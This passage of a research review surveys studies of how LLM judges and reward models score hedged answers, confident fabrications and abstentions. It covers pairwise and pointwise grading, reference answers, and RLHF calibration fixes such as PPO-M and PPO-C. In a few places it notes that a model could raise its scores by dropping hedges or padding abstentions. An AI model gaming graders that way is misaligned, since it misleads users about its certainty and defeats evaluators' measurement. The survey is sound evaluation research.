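*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026), a student research workshop paper, tests whether the penalty extends to other languages. Its benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, starts from 320 short factual questions, each with a reference answer and a false alternative. Each answer appears in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), once as an assertive sentence and once with a mild hedge such as "I think" or "probably", for a total of 5,120 items. The only judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and it always receives the reference answer.

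In a pilot with 80 items from five questions, the judge accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones, which seemed to confirm the penalty. Datta and Baitalik then read the errors and found that some of their templates produced unnatural or ambiguous sentences, especially in Hindi, which the judge could plausibly have misread. They rewrote the templates, added checks for faulty items and ran the full benchmark.

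The penalty disappeared, with GPT-4o-mini accepting 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. It graded 99.8% of all items correctly, and none of its ten errors seems to have come from hedging. Seven occurred because the benchmark listed "Luna" as a wrong answer when the right answer was the Moon.

But the Hindi templates can't explain the whole pilot result. If the pilot had the same balance as the full benchmark, it contained 20 correct hedged answers, five in each language. The judge rejected eight of them, so at least three rejections were in other languages. Faulty templates or the choice of questions could have caused those too, but with so few items it is hard to tell.

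Hedges still affected the verdicts when Datta and Baitalik asked the same judge which of two answers was more correct and allowed ties.

| Pair | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both answers wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct against assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. But when both answers were correct, it chose the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. It could have declared a tie, as it did in most pairs where both answers were wrong. Datta and Baitalik conclude that confidence acts as a tie-breaker between correct answers.

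They also offer a less worrying explanation. The reference is a short, direct answer, and the assertive version looks more like it than the hedged version does. A judge that has to pick the more correct answer may choose the closer match. The study had no human graders, so it is unknown whether people would do the same with these pairs.

### Why the two studies disagree

In EMBER, GPT-4o did 19 points worse at judging GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged, while GPT-4o-mini showed no penalty for hedging in PolyJudge-Uncertain. In both tests, the judge graded one factual answer at a time and had a reference. Judge strength probably doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini is the smaller model. It may still explain why Llama-3-8B did so much worse than Llama-3-70B within EMBER.

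PolyJudge-Uncertain's answers might also be too easy to grade. They are single sentences that closely match the reference, so there are few borderline cases in which a hedge could change the verdict. But some of EMBER's answers were nearly as easy to grade. GPT-4o accepted 98.4% of GPT-4's correct TriviaQA answers when they were plain, but only 76.7% when they were hedged.

The wording of the hedges is a more convincing explanation. EMBER's phrases of doubt include "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" and "seems unlikely", which together make up 21% of the distribution Lee and colleagues sampled from. The first two express abstention, and "seems unlikely" can deny the answer it accompanies. One EMBER item begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a character and the actor who plays him. A judge that rejects such a sentence may be reacting to the contradiction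 rather than the doubt. Rejecting nearly every right answer that contains one of these three phrases could by itself explain GPT-4o's loss of 19 points, but not Llama-3-8B's loss of 47. Breaking down the verdicts by phrase would test this explanation.

Whether the judge has a reference answer probably matters most in the pairwise tests. EMBER's judges had to determine which output was correct without one, and GPT-4o preferred a plain wrong output to a hedged right one in 11.7% of cases. When both outputs were plain, it still chose the wrong one in 6.7%. GPT-4o-mini, which had the right answer in its prompt, made the same mistake in 0.2% of cases. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ, but a judge that has the answer has less need to rely on tone.

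Neither study ran a direct test, which would give the same judge the same questions with both sets of phrases. Until someone does, the safest interpretation is that mild hedges lower scores little or not at all when a competent judge checks a short answer against a reference, and lower them more when the judge is weak or the hedge sounds like a refusal to answer.

### Why a choice shows what a grade hides

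GPT-4o-mini accepted the assertive and hedged versions equally often when it graded them separately, but it nearly always chose the assertive one when it saw them together. These results are compatible because a difference too small to change a yes-or-no grade can still decide a forced choice.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured this gap using four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. They took pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive tone, with instructions not to alter its facts, and asked the judges again. The preference flipped in 35.5% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly and in 9.0% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

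Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs of answers that followed all the formatting instructions equally well. The prompt asked only about formatting and allowed ties. The judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave the answers equal scores 85% to 93% of the time when grading them separately. When the researchers made a non-compliant answer more assertive, the two larger judges ranked it above a compliant one more often in direct comparisons, while their separate scores stayed reliable. An assertive rewrite changes the tone of the whole answer, which may explain why it helped here when EMBER's added phrases of certainty did not.

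A judge may even identify a flaw in an answer and still choose that answer. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) used 319 pairs in which one answer looks good but fails to follow the instruction. GPT-4o-mini picked the right answer in 78% of pairs when it scored the answers separately and in 68% when it compared them. The researchers also read 100 of the judges' explanations for wrong pairwise choices. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weakness of the answer it then chose.

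Pairwise judging is sometimes better than pointwise judging. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, Jeong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human preferences 67% of the time when it compared answers and 62% when it scored them separately. Seeing both answers helps when there is a real difference between them. It is most likely to mislead the judge when the answers are equally good, or when the worse one has the more appealing style.

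Some pairwise verdicts are also noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated the same comparisons 50 times on 29 tasks with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that task, and the average scores of the two answers differed by less than 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. Such noise can't explain a result of 1,276 wins to none, especially since Datta and Baitalik randomised the order of the answers. GPT-4o-mini consistently prefers assertive answers, but its verdicts don't measure how strong that preference is.

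Hedging can also lower pointwise scores when the judge grades more than correctness. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers to job interview questions. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model tested scored hedged answers lower. An interviewer may have reasons to value confidence, so the gap is not purely an error. But the result suggests that the clean pointwise scores in PolyJudge-Uncertain depend on asking the judge a narrow question about a short fact.

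### Evidence from newer judges

No one appears to have published a rerun of EMBER on the judges of 2026. The nearest retest is *Style over Substance?* (2026), which examines language models as reviewers of scientific papers. The researchers prepared more and less confident versions of 504 papers and had three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score them from 1 to 10. Inserting hedges into the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models.

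Inserting words of certainty into the less confident versions also lowered the scores from all three. EMBER likewise found a penalty for emphatic phrases. Part of the penalty may therefore come from adding any phrase to a finished text, because the addition can clash with the wording around it. The faulty templates in the PolyJudge-Uncertain pilot suggest the same. Reviewers also judge more than correctness, and might fairly mark down a paper that is vague or claims too much.

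Other recent work shows that some older biases have faded. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave seven language-model judges nine of the bias tests that Ye and colleagues had collected. Five of the judges date from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of two answers hardly changed these five judges' verdicts, whereas GPT-4 was inconsistent on about a third of the pairs of similar answers that Zheng and colleagues gave it in 2023.

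None of the nine tests concerns hedging. The closest is a test of emotional tone, which Lukassen and colleagues also ran on typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models were more biased than the language-model judges of 2026, so the figure should not be applied to those judges. In most of the tests, the changes mainly flipped verdicts the decision models had been unsure about, much as confidence decided between equally correct answers in PolyJudge-Uncertain.

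Judges can also favor a particular style even when the order of the answers barely affects their choices. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports almost no effect of position in five judges, but four of them strongly preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Newer judges may therefore still be influenced by hedges, even though they have become more consistent in other ways.

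### Why hedges do not settle the case of abstentions

A judge can check a hedged answer such as "I think it was October 23, 2018" by comparing the date with the reference or with its own knowledge. An abstention such as "I don't know when it was certified Gold" contains no date to compare, so a judge's treatment of hedged answers doesn't show how it would rank an abstention.

In PolyJudge-Uncertain, confident errors almost never beat hedged truths. This result does not carry over to abstentions, because the judge in those pairs could choose an answer that matched the reference, while neither a fabrication nor an abstention matches it.

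## Experiments that set a fabricated answer against an abstention

A judge may prefer the fabricated November date to "I don't know when it was certified Gold" because it fails to detect that the date is false, or because it favors a specific answer even when it detects the error.

A judge that doesn't know whether the date is right often still has reason to prefer the abstention. If an error loses 1 point, picking the date makes sense only if it is more likely than not to be right. GPT-4o was right on 39% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. A judge that knew only this figure should expect the date to lose about 0.23 points on average, so it should prefer the abstention. If it picks the date anyway, it either overestimates the chance that the date is right, which is a kind of ignorance, or prefers to give errors less weight than the scoring rule does.

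### How to tell ignorance from taste

A judge may pick a fabricated answer over an abstention because it doesn't know the answer is false, or because it prefers the fabrication even when it does know. Showing the judge the same pair with and without the correct answer in the prompt separates these two causes, because the correct answer should remove only the first. Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge picks the fabrication in 70% of pairs without the correct answer and in 20% with it. Lack of knowledge would then account for 50 of the 70 percentage points, and preference for the other 20.

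The experiment has to control for two biases, order and length. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. Length is harder to control. The two sentences about the album are almost equally long, but models often surround a fabrication with more invented details, while there is little to add to an abstention. A researcher could lengthen the abstention with advice on where to look up the date, but that would also make it more useful. It is cleaner to cut the fabrication to one sentence and test the longer abstention separately.

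The experiment also needs pairs that set the abstention against the correct answer. A judge that picks the abstention in these pairs too is favouring abstentions rather than detecting fabrications.

A judge may not rely on the correct answer even when the prompt includes it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. A judge that had learned the November date might therefore favor it even with October 23 in the prompt, and the researcher could mistake this error for a preference for fabricated answers. To catch this, the researcher can ask the judge separately whether the date is correct, and count a choice as a preference only when the judge marks the date as wrong and picks it anyway. Testing the judge on the question beforehand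 is less reliable, because a wrong answer can mislead a judge that answers correctly on its own, as happened to GPT-4 with the price of the books.

There may be no published experiment in which LLM judges compare a fabricated answer with an honest abstention. The closest studies each cover half of that comparison. Some test whether judges can tell false answers from true ones, which measures what the judges know. Others test how judges treat refusals and clarifying questions, which reveals more about their preferences.

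### How often judges accept what they cannot check

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the test for ignorance. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and human experts marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge saw one right and one wrong answer in both orders and had to pick the more correct one. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate those it got right from those it got wrong.

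The table shows how well each judge's choices agreed with the experts', measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, with reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
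| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it could not answer itself, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on them. A correct reference restored most of the lost agreement. The prompt covered only correctness, so a preference for detailed answers should have had little effect, and the low scores without a reference mainly reflect the judges' lack of knowledge.

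The improvement comes mainly from what the judge learns from the reference, not from the mere presence of one. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question and 0.69 with the correct one. This makes the test described above more credible.

Some judges that don't know the answer believe a false one. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references on questions it had got wrong, its agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16. On average, judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, especially when they had no reference or had written the reference themselves. A model that fabricates an answer may therefore be a particularly bad judge of it.

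All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models can answer more factual questions correctly. But better judges won't necessarily solve the problem, because the questions on which a model should abstain also get harder as models improve. If a new model can't correctly state when an album went Gold, a judge of the same generation probably can't either, unless it can search the web.

More recent studies find the same leniency. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first checked what the judges knew about the task, then varied whether and where the prompt contained the reference answer. Without it, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding it reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human grades on part of the data generally supported the new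 verdicts. The 85% is the most extreme result, so it is not a typical rate of false acceptance.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports the judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs. This is the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, and guessing would score 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. With the reference, it rejected only 4.4% of right answers, which implies that it still accepted about 12% of wrong ones. Part of the reference's advantage comes from simple matching, since a right answer repeats the reference.

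Judges that give a score instead of a verdict are also generous. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated responses to 5,000 prompts without references, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most responses looking strong when judged in isolation. "I don't know" is presumably an exception. If so, a fabrication would score as high as most other responses, and the abstention would score well below it.

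### Finding one false detail

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested judges on errors that are hard to spot. They collected highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum for science questions, and had a language model change a fact in each by negating a statement or replacing a term. In one answer, for example, it changed "your DNA" to "your RNA" in a statement about what cells sometimes copy incorrectly. Human annotators kept only altered answers that were coherent and false. Wang and colleagues call such errors scientific confabulations.

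Nine models then looked for the errors in 1,001 pairs of original and altered answers, without a reference. They graded answers one at a time, and in a separate task they picked the false answer from each pair. The table gives results for five of the nine. Its first two columns are calculated from the precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report.

| Judge | False answers accepted | True answers rejected | Accuracy, one at a time | Accuracy, side by side |
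|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 18% | 62% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 34% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42% | 27% | 65% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 55% | 67% | 50% |

GPT-4o-mini accepted more than half of the false answers, enough to cancel the deterrent effect of a 1-point penalty. Llama-3.3-70B accepted few false answers, but only because it rejected most answers, including more than half of the true ones.

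A model can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. When Wang and colleagues asked models to mark the false passage, GPT-4o found fewer than half of the replaced terms. For the open models, 61% of the wrongly marked passages were unrelated to the error and were often just prominent scientific words.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that comparing two answers was harder than grading one. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of false answers a judge catches with the share of answers it flags that are actually false, fell from 0.67 to 0.53 when it saw the answers side by side. But its accuracy fell only from 67% to 60%, and the two F1 scores don't seem comparable, because the side-by-side score appears to be an average over the judge's possible replies. For Gemma-3-12B, this average seems to include a third reply that was never correct, which would explain why its F1 score fell from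 0.63 to 0.48 while its accuracy rose. By accuracy, six of the nine models did worse side by side and three did better, two of them only slightly.

The paper suggests that the models compared answers superficially. Position bias may be another cause. GPT-4o's side-by-side precision was 0.73, its recall 0.59 and its F1 score 0.53. A judge that erred equally often in both positions would have nearly equal values for all three. The reported values would fit a judge that flagged the answer in the same position in almost nine out of ten pairs. A test comparing fabrications with abstentions could be badly misleading if it showed each pair in only one order.

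Direct comparison can also help a judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 distinct scores when it rated responses separately, so most comparisons within a prompt ended in ties. Asking it to choose between two responses recovered differences that the scores had hidden. Across 7,000 pairs, its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the two responses were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart. The ReFACT pairs are very close, since they differ in a single fact. A fabrication and an abstention look very different, so a direct comparison would probably produce a clear verdict, but that verdict could still be wrong.

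### How judges treat responses that don't answer

In Datta and Baitalik's experiment, GPT-4o-mini preferred the more assertive of two correct answers even though it had the reference in its prompt. The judges that Jeong and colleagues tested chose answers whose flaws the judges themselves had described. Ignorance can't explain either result. The best evidence that judges have a preference that works against abstentions concerns refusals.

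In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which four people compared each pair of responses. They selected pairs on which the people disagreed and whose prompts came from a collection about harmful requests, then recorded which response a language-model judge preferred. The first row of the table compares responses that complied with responses that refused. In the other rows, both responses refused, but only one had the named feature.

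| Feature of the response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the request | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Refuses and encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Refuses and proposes a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Refuses and criticises the request | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Refuses with a flat statement that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The first row is weak evidence about fabrication, because a response that complies with a request may be entirely true. The comparisons between refusals are more useful because neither response gives the user what they asked for, so the judge can't be mistaking a false answer for a true one. It still usually marks down the flat statement of inability. The abstention "I don't know when it was certified Gold" may likewise lose points for offering nothing further, regardless of how the judge rates the alternative.

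This could still be good judgement, because someone who asks about a dangerous medical problem is better off with a refusal that directs them to a doctor than with one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs on which people disagreed, so the judge was not overruling a human consensus.

Their results on ambiguous requests are closer to abstention. Some models respond by asking what the user means, and others answer several interpretations at once. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge gave the answers covering several interpretations an average of 8.48 and the clarifying questions 6.94. In WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous prompts to which one model had replied with a question. The question lost in five of the six.

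Those six prompts resemble the AbstentionBench question about how much prednisone to give a dog of unknown weight, where a model can ask for the weight or assume one. Six cases are very few, and answering an ambiguous question under a reasonable interpretation isn't fabrication. The result is consistent with a preference for attempts, but it doesn't show that judges prefer attempts they know to be false.

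In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) evaluated his own tool for summarising how a person tends to reason. A language model had to predict how 14 historical figures behaved in episodes from their autobiographies. Five judges scored each prediction from 1 to 5 against the original passage, which gave them the right answer. Gulaya later examined 192 responses that contained phrases such as "I cannot confirm" and classified them as refusals. Most were what this report calls abstentions, since the model lacked the information to make a prediction.

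They scored 1.27 on average, close to the minimum. Individual judges' averages ranged from 1.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1.41 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in between.

The rubric required these low scores, so they don't reveal the judges' own preferences. It assigned a 1 to responses that refuse or miss the point entirely and a 2 to wrong predictions. A judge that followed it would score a wrong prediction above an honest abstention, even if it detected the error and would have scored the abstention higher without the rubric. To measure a judge's own preference, researchers have to leave such instructions out.

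When the judges departed from the rubric, they scored abstentions higher than it allowed. They gave 9.4% of the 192 responses an average score of 2 or more, typically when the response included related facts or named the missing information. One abstention about Mary Seacole, the Jamaican nurse and memoirist, scored 2.80 because it included such facts. In a wider set of responses, abstentions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.62 and those by Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.38. Gulaya attributes the difference to Sonnet's tendency to make plausible remarks about the person before declining to predict.

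Length probably contributed. When the model had no information about the person beyond its training, longer responses tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation almost disappeared when the model received relevant facts. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues compared refusals, the judge preferred those that offered something more. Judges seem to penalize a bare abstention more for offering nothing else than for admitting ignorance. If that is right, a model could raise its score by padding its abstentions, without becoming more honest.

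### What a direct comparison would probably find

A judge that marks a fabrication as correct will almost certainly rank it above an abstention. The rate at which judges accept false answers is therefore a rough estimate of how often they would prefer a fabrication simply because they don't know it is false. For GPT-4o on the ReFACT answers, that rate is 34%.

In the other 66% of cases, GPT-4o recognises that the answer is false, so the verdict depends on whether it prefers a false answer or an abstention. If it always preferred the abstention in those cases, the fabrication would win 34% of the time overall. If it preferred the fabrication in half of them, the total would be 67%. The studies of refusals suggest some preference for answers over abstentions, but they can't show how strong it is when the judge recognises the answer as false, so the evidence doesn't narrow the range.

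The 34% figure won't hold for every kind of question either. It may be lower for scientific errors cruder than those in ReFACT and higher for obscure dates.

Giving the judge a reference answer would prevent most failures to recognize a fabrication, though in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* the judge still accepted about 12% of wrong answers with the reference in the prompt. If a judge with a reference picked fabrications over abstentions much more often than it marked fabrications as correct, it would likely be preferring them despite recognizing that they were wrong. An inexpensive experiment with a few hundred questions could settle this for a given judge and prompt.

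### When the attempt deserves to win

Judges are sometimes right to prefer an attempt, because models abstain on some questions they could answer. One prompt in the data of Zhang and colleagues reads "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". One response said the expression could not be evaluated, while the other offered an interpretation. The answer is 20, and a model that can read the odd spelling has no reason to abstain. The judge usually sees only the response, so it can't tell whether a model that says "I don't know" lacks the answer or hasn't tried to find it.

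But a grader can discourage laziness without rewarding false answers. Even under a rule that penalises errors, a model that can work out the 20 already scores better by answering than by abstaining. Ranking false answers above abstentions adds an incentive to answer only for models likely to be wrong.

The stronger defence is that a partly wrong answer can still help. The original answers in ReFACT are 500 to 1,000 characters long, and someone who reads a version with one altered fact may still learn a good deal from the rest, whereas an abstention would teach them nothing. Gulaya's rubric reflects the same idea by giving a 3 to a prediction that concerns the right kind of behaviour but gets the outcome wrong. How much a partly wrong answer helps depends on the error. A wrong term in an account of ageing is a small flaw, but a wrong dose makes an otherwise accurate answer about a drug dangerous.

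People also disagree about when an attempt is better, as the split votes in Zhang and colleagues' data show. A judge that reflected this disagreement would often declare a tie. The judge they tested named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided people, about as often as in the pairs on which people agreed (73.1%). In a benchmark that uses such a judge, a model that asks for clarification or declines would keep losing points on cases where people disagree.

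Even the fabricated album date is partly right, since *Cry Pretty* went Gold in 2018 and the invented date is only 22 days off. Someone who wanted just the year would get more from the fabrication than from "I don't know", although they could not tell which part of the date to trust. A model that knew only the year could have given the same help by replying, "It was in 2018, but I don't know the exact date."

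## What human raters and reward models prefer

LLM judges may mark down hedged answers because people do. Chatbots learn much of their style from human ratings, and the models used as judges have usually been trained the same way. Human raters do seem to contribute to the bias, but reward models trained on their choices penalise hedging more heavily than the raters did.

### How raters' habits enter the score

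In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from raters' choices between two responses to the same prompt. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the usual method. Developers take a language model that already follows instructions and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score, R. For each pair, training minimises

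−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the gap between the two scores into the predicted probability of the rater's choice. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

The formula uses only which response won, not why it won. Suppose raters pick the unhedged version over the hedged one in 55% of pairs that are otherwise identical. The best-fitting gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), so the reward model scores unhedged answers about 0.20 points higher, whether they are true or false. This bonus would mainly decide between answers of similar quality, because the gap is 2.2 points when raters prefer one answer 90% of the time. But a model in training can gain the 0.20 points on every question by leaving out its hedges.

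### Weak habits and a large penalty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the bias in both a reward model and the human choices it was trained on. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score responses to questions about capital cities, using 30 phrasings common in model output, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. With these averages, the formula above predicts that raters would choose a plain statement over a hedged one 99.7% of the time.

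The raters were far less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in four datasets used to train the reward model.

| Expression | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedged and emphatic expressions were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

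Even the bias against uncertainty is hard to establish from these data, because the texts didn't differ only in how certain they sounded. When the researchers gave nine language models multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. If the rated texts followed the same pattern, raters who cared only about correctness would have rejected more of the hedged ones. People also may not have made all the choices, since one of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name.

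The reward model may have exaggerated a weak preference among human raters. Or it may score short answers about capitals unreliably, because they are very different from the summaries and conversations it was trained on. But it ranks plain, emphatic and hedged answers in the same order as most judges in EMBER, which is consistent with both rankings coming from human ratings but doesn't prove that they do.

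Comparing models at different stages of training gives some further support. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 models expressed doubt more often than certainty before RLHF, while the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, although their later versions had also received other training.

### Numbers instead of phrases

Leng and colleagues tested stated confidence scores on response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that labels one response in each pair as better. They added a request for a confidence rating to each prompt and a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. The scores were random numbers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

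When two responses were identical except for the confidence rating, the reward models consistently gave the higher score to the one with high confidence, even for responses that RewardBench labels as worse. When the better response had a low confidence rating and the worse one had a high rating, the reward models picked the worse one much more often than they did without the ratings. All the reward models tested had this bias, but it was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a confidence rating.

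These tests compare high confidence ratings with low ones and include no answers without a rating. The reward models may therefore be penalizing stated doubt rather than rewarding stated certainty. The OpenAssistant scores suggest that a penalty for doubt is at least part of the explanation, since emphatic answers scored below plain ones.

The researchers also asked two models to rate their own confidence before and after preference training. One was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, both models gave a wide range of confidence ratings before this training and mostly high ones afterwards.

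Leng and colleagues report that PPO made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. When models answered without first explaining their reasoning, calibration error rose on five of six tests for Mistral-7B but fell on four of six for Llama3-8B. On CommonsenseQA, Llama3-8B's error fell from 20.8 to 17.3 points while its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from about 92.6% to 93.7%, and the error fell because its accuracy rose more than its confidence did.

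### Two corrections

PPO-M, one of the corrections Leng and colleagues propose, retrains the reward model. It makes two versions of each response in a preference pair, one with high confidence and one with low. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence version higher for the chosen response and the low-confidence version higher for the rejected one. The method needs no answer key because it treats the rater's choice as a sign of quality. But if a rater chose a fabricated answer, PPO-M would teach the reward model to reward confidence in the fabrication.

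The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence rating from the response, scores the bare answer and compares that score, r, with a running average of recent scores, m. The final reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 then earns 3 with full confidence and 1 with none. An answer that scores 0 earns −1 with full confidence and 1 with none.

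The reward is linear in s, so a model maximizes it by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average and no confidence otherwise. Like Burns's score, PPO-C therefore gives a model no reason to report 70% confidence when it is 70% sure.

The table shows Llama3-8B's calibration error, in percentage points, when it answered without explaining its reasoning.

| Test | Before PPO | Standard PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
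|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Both corrections reduced the error on all six tests compared with standard PPO, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.5 points. But four of the six errors were still above 30 points, and the models' confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right. AUC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After either correction, Llama3-8B scored between 0.49 and 0.61. The corrections mainly lowered its overall confidence, which is less useful than confidence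 ratings that show which answers to doubt.

A version of PPO-M for DPO did better on AUC in some tests. For example, it raised Mistral-7B's AUC on SciQ from 0.58 to 0.72, although the calibration error there rose slightly.

### A retest in 2026

Most of these reward models are now out of date, but newer ones have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model from 2023 and one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

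All five reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Their accuracy in picking right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. The experiment did not test abstentions, because every hedge came with an answer.

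In a separate test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers. The four newer reward models tended to favour higher confidence on questions where they could identify the right answer themselves. Their correlations were weak (0.07 to 0.35), and the OpenAssistant model's was practically zero. Newer reward models therefore partly account for whether confidence is justified, though they still penalise hedges too much.

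Much of that penalty seems to be a simple reaction to wording. Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, then removed that component before scoring. This reduced the penalty in all five models and left their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. Each model then scored plain answers higher on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where it had not.

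The same study suggests that length may affect abstentions differently in different reward models. The OpenAssistant model strongly favoured long answers, which would lower the score of a short "I don't know". On mathematics questions, several newer reward models gave lower scores to wordy correct answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias towards length.

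### "Which is better?" and "Is it correct?"

The bias in preference data seems to conflict with EMBER's small human comparison, in which hedges hardly changed people's grades. But those people were checking answers against a reference, and "I think it was October 23, 2018" contains the right date with or without "I think". A rater choosing the better answer can also consider tone, directness and how useful the answer seems, and without a reference may reasonably take a hedge as a sign that the answer is wrong. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in PolyJudge-Uncertain also depended on whether it was grading answers or choosing between them.

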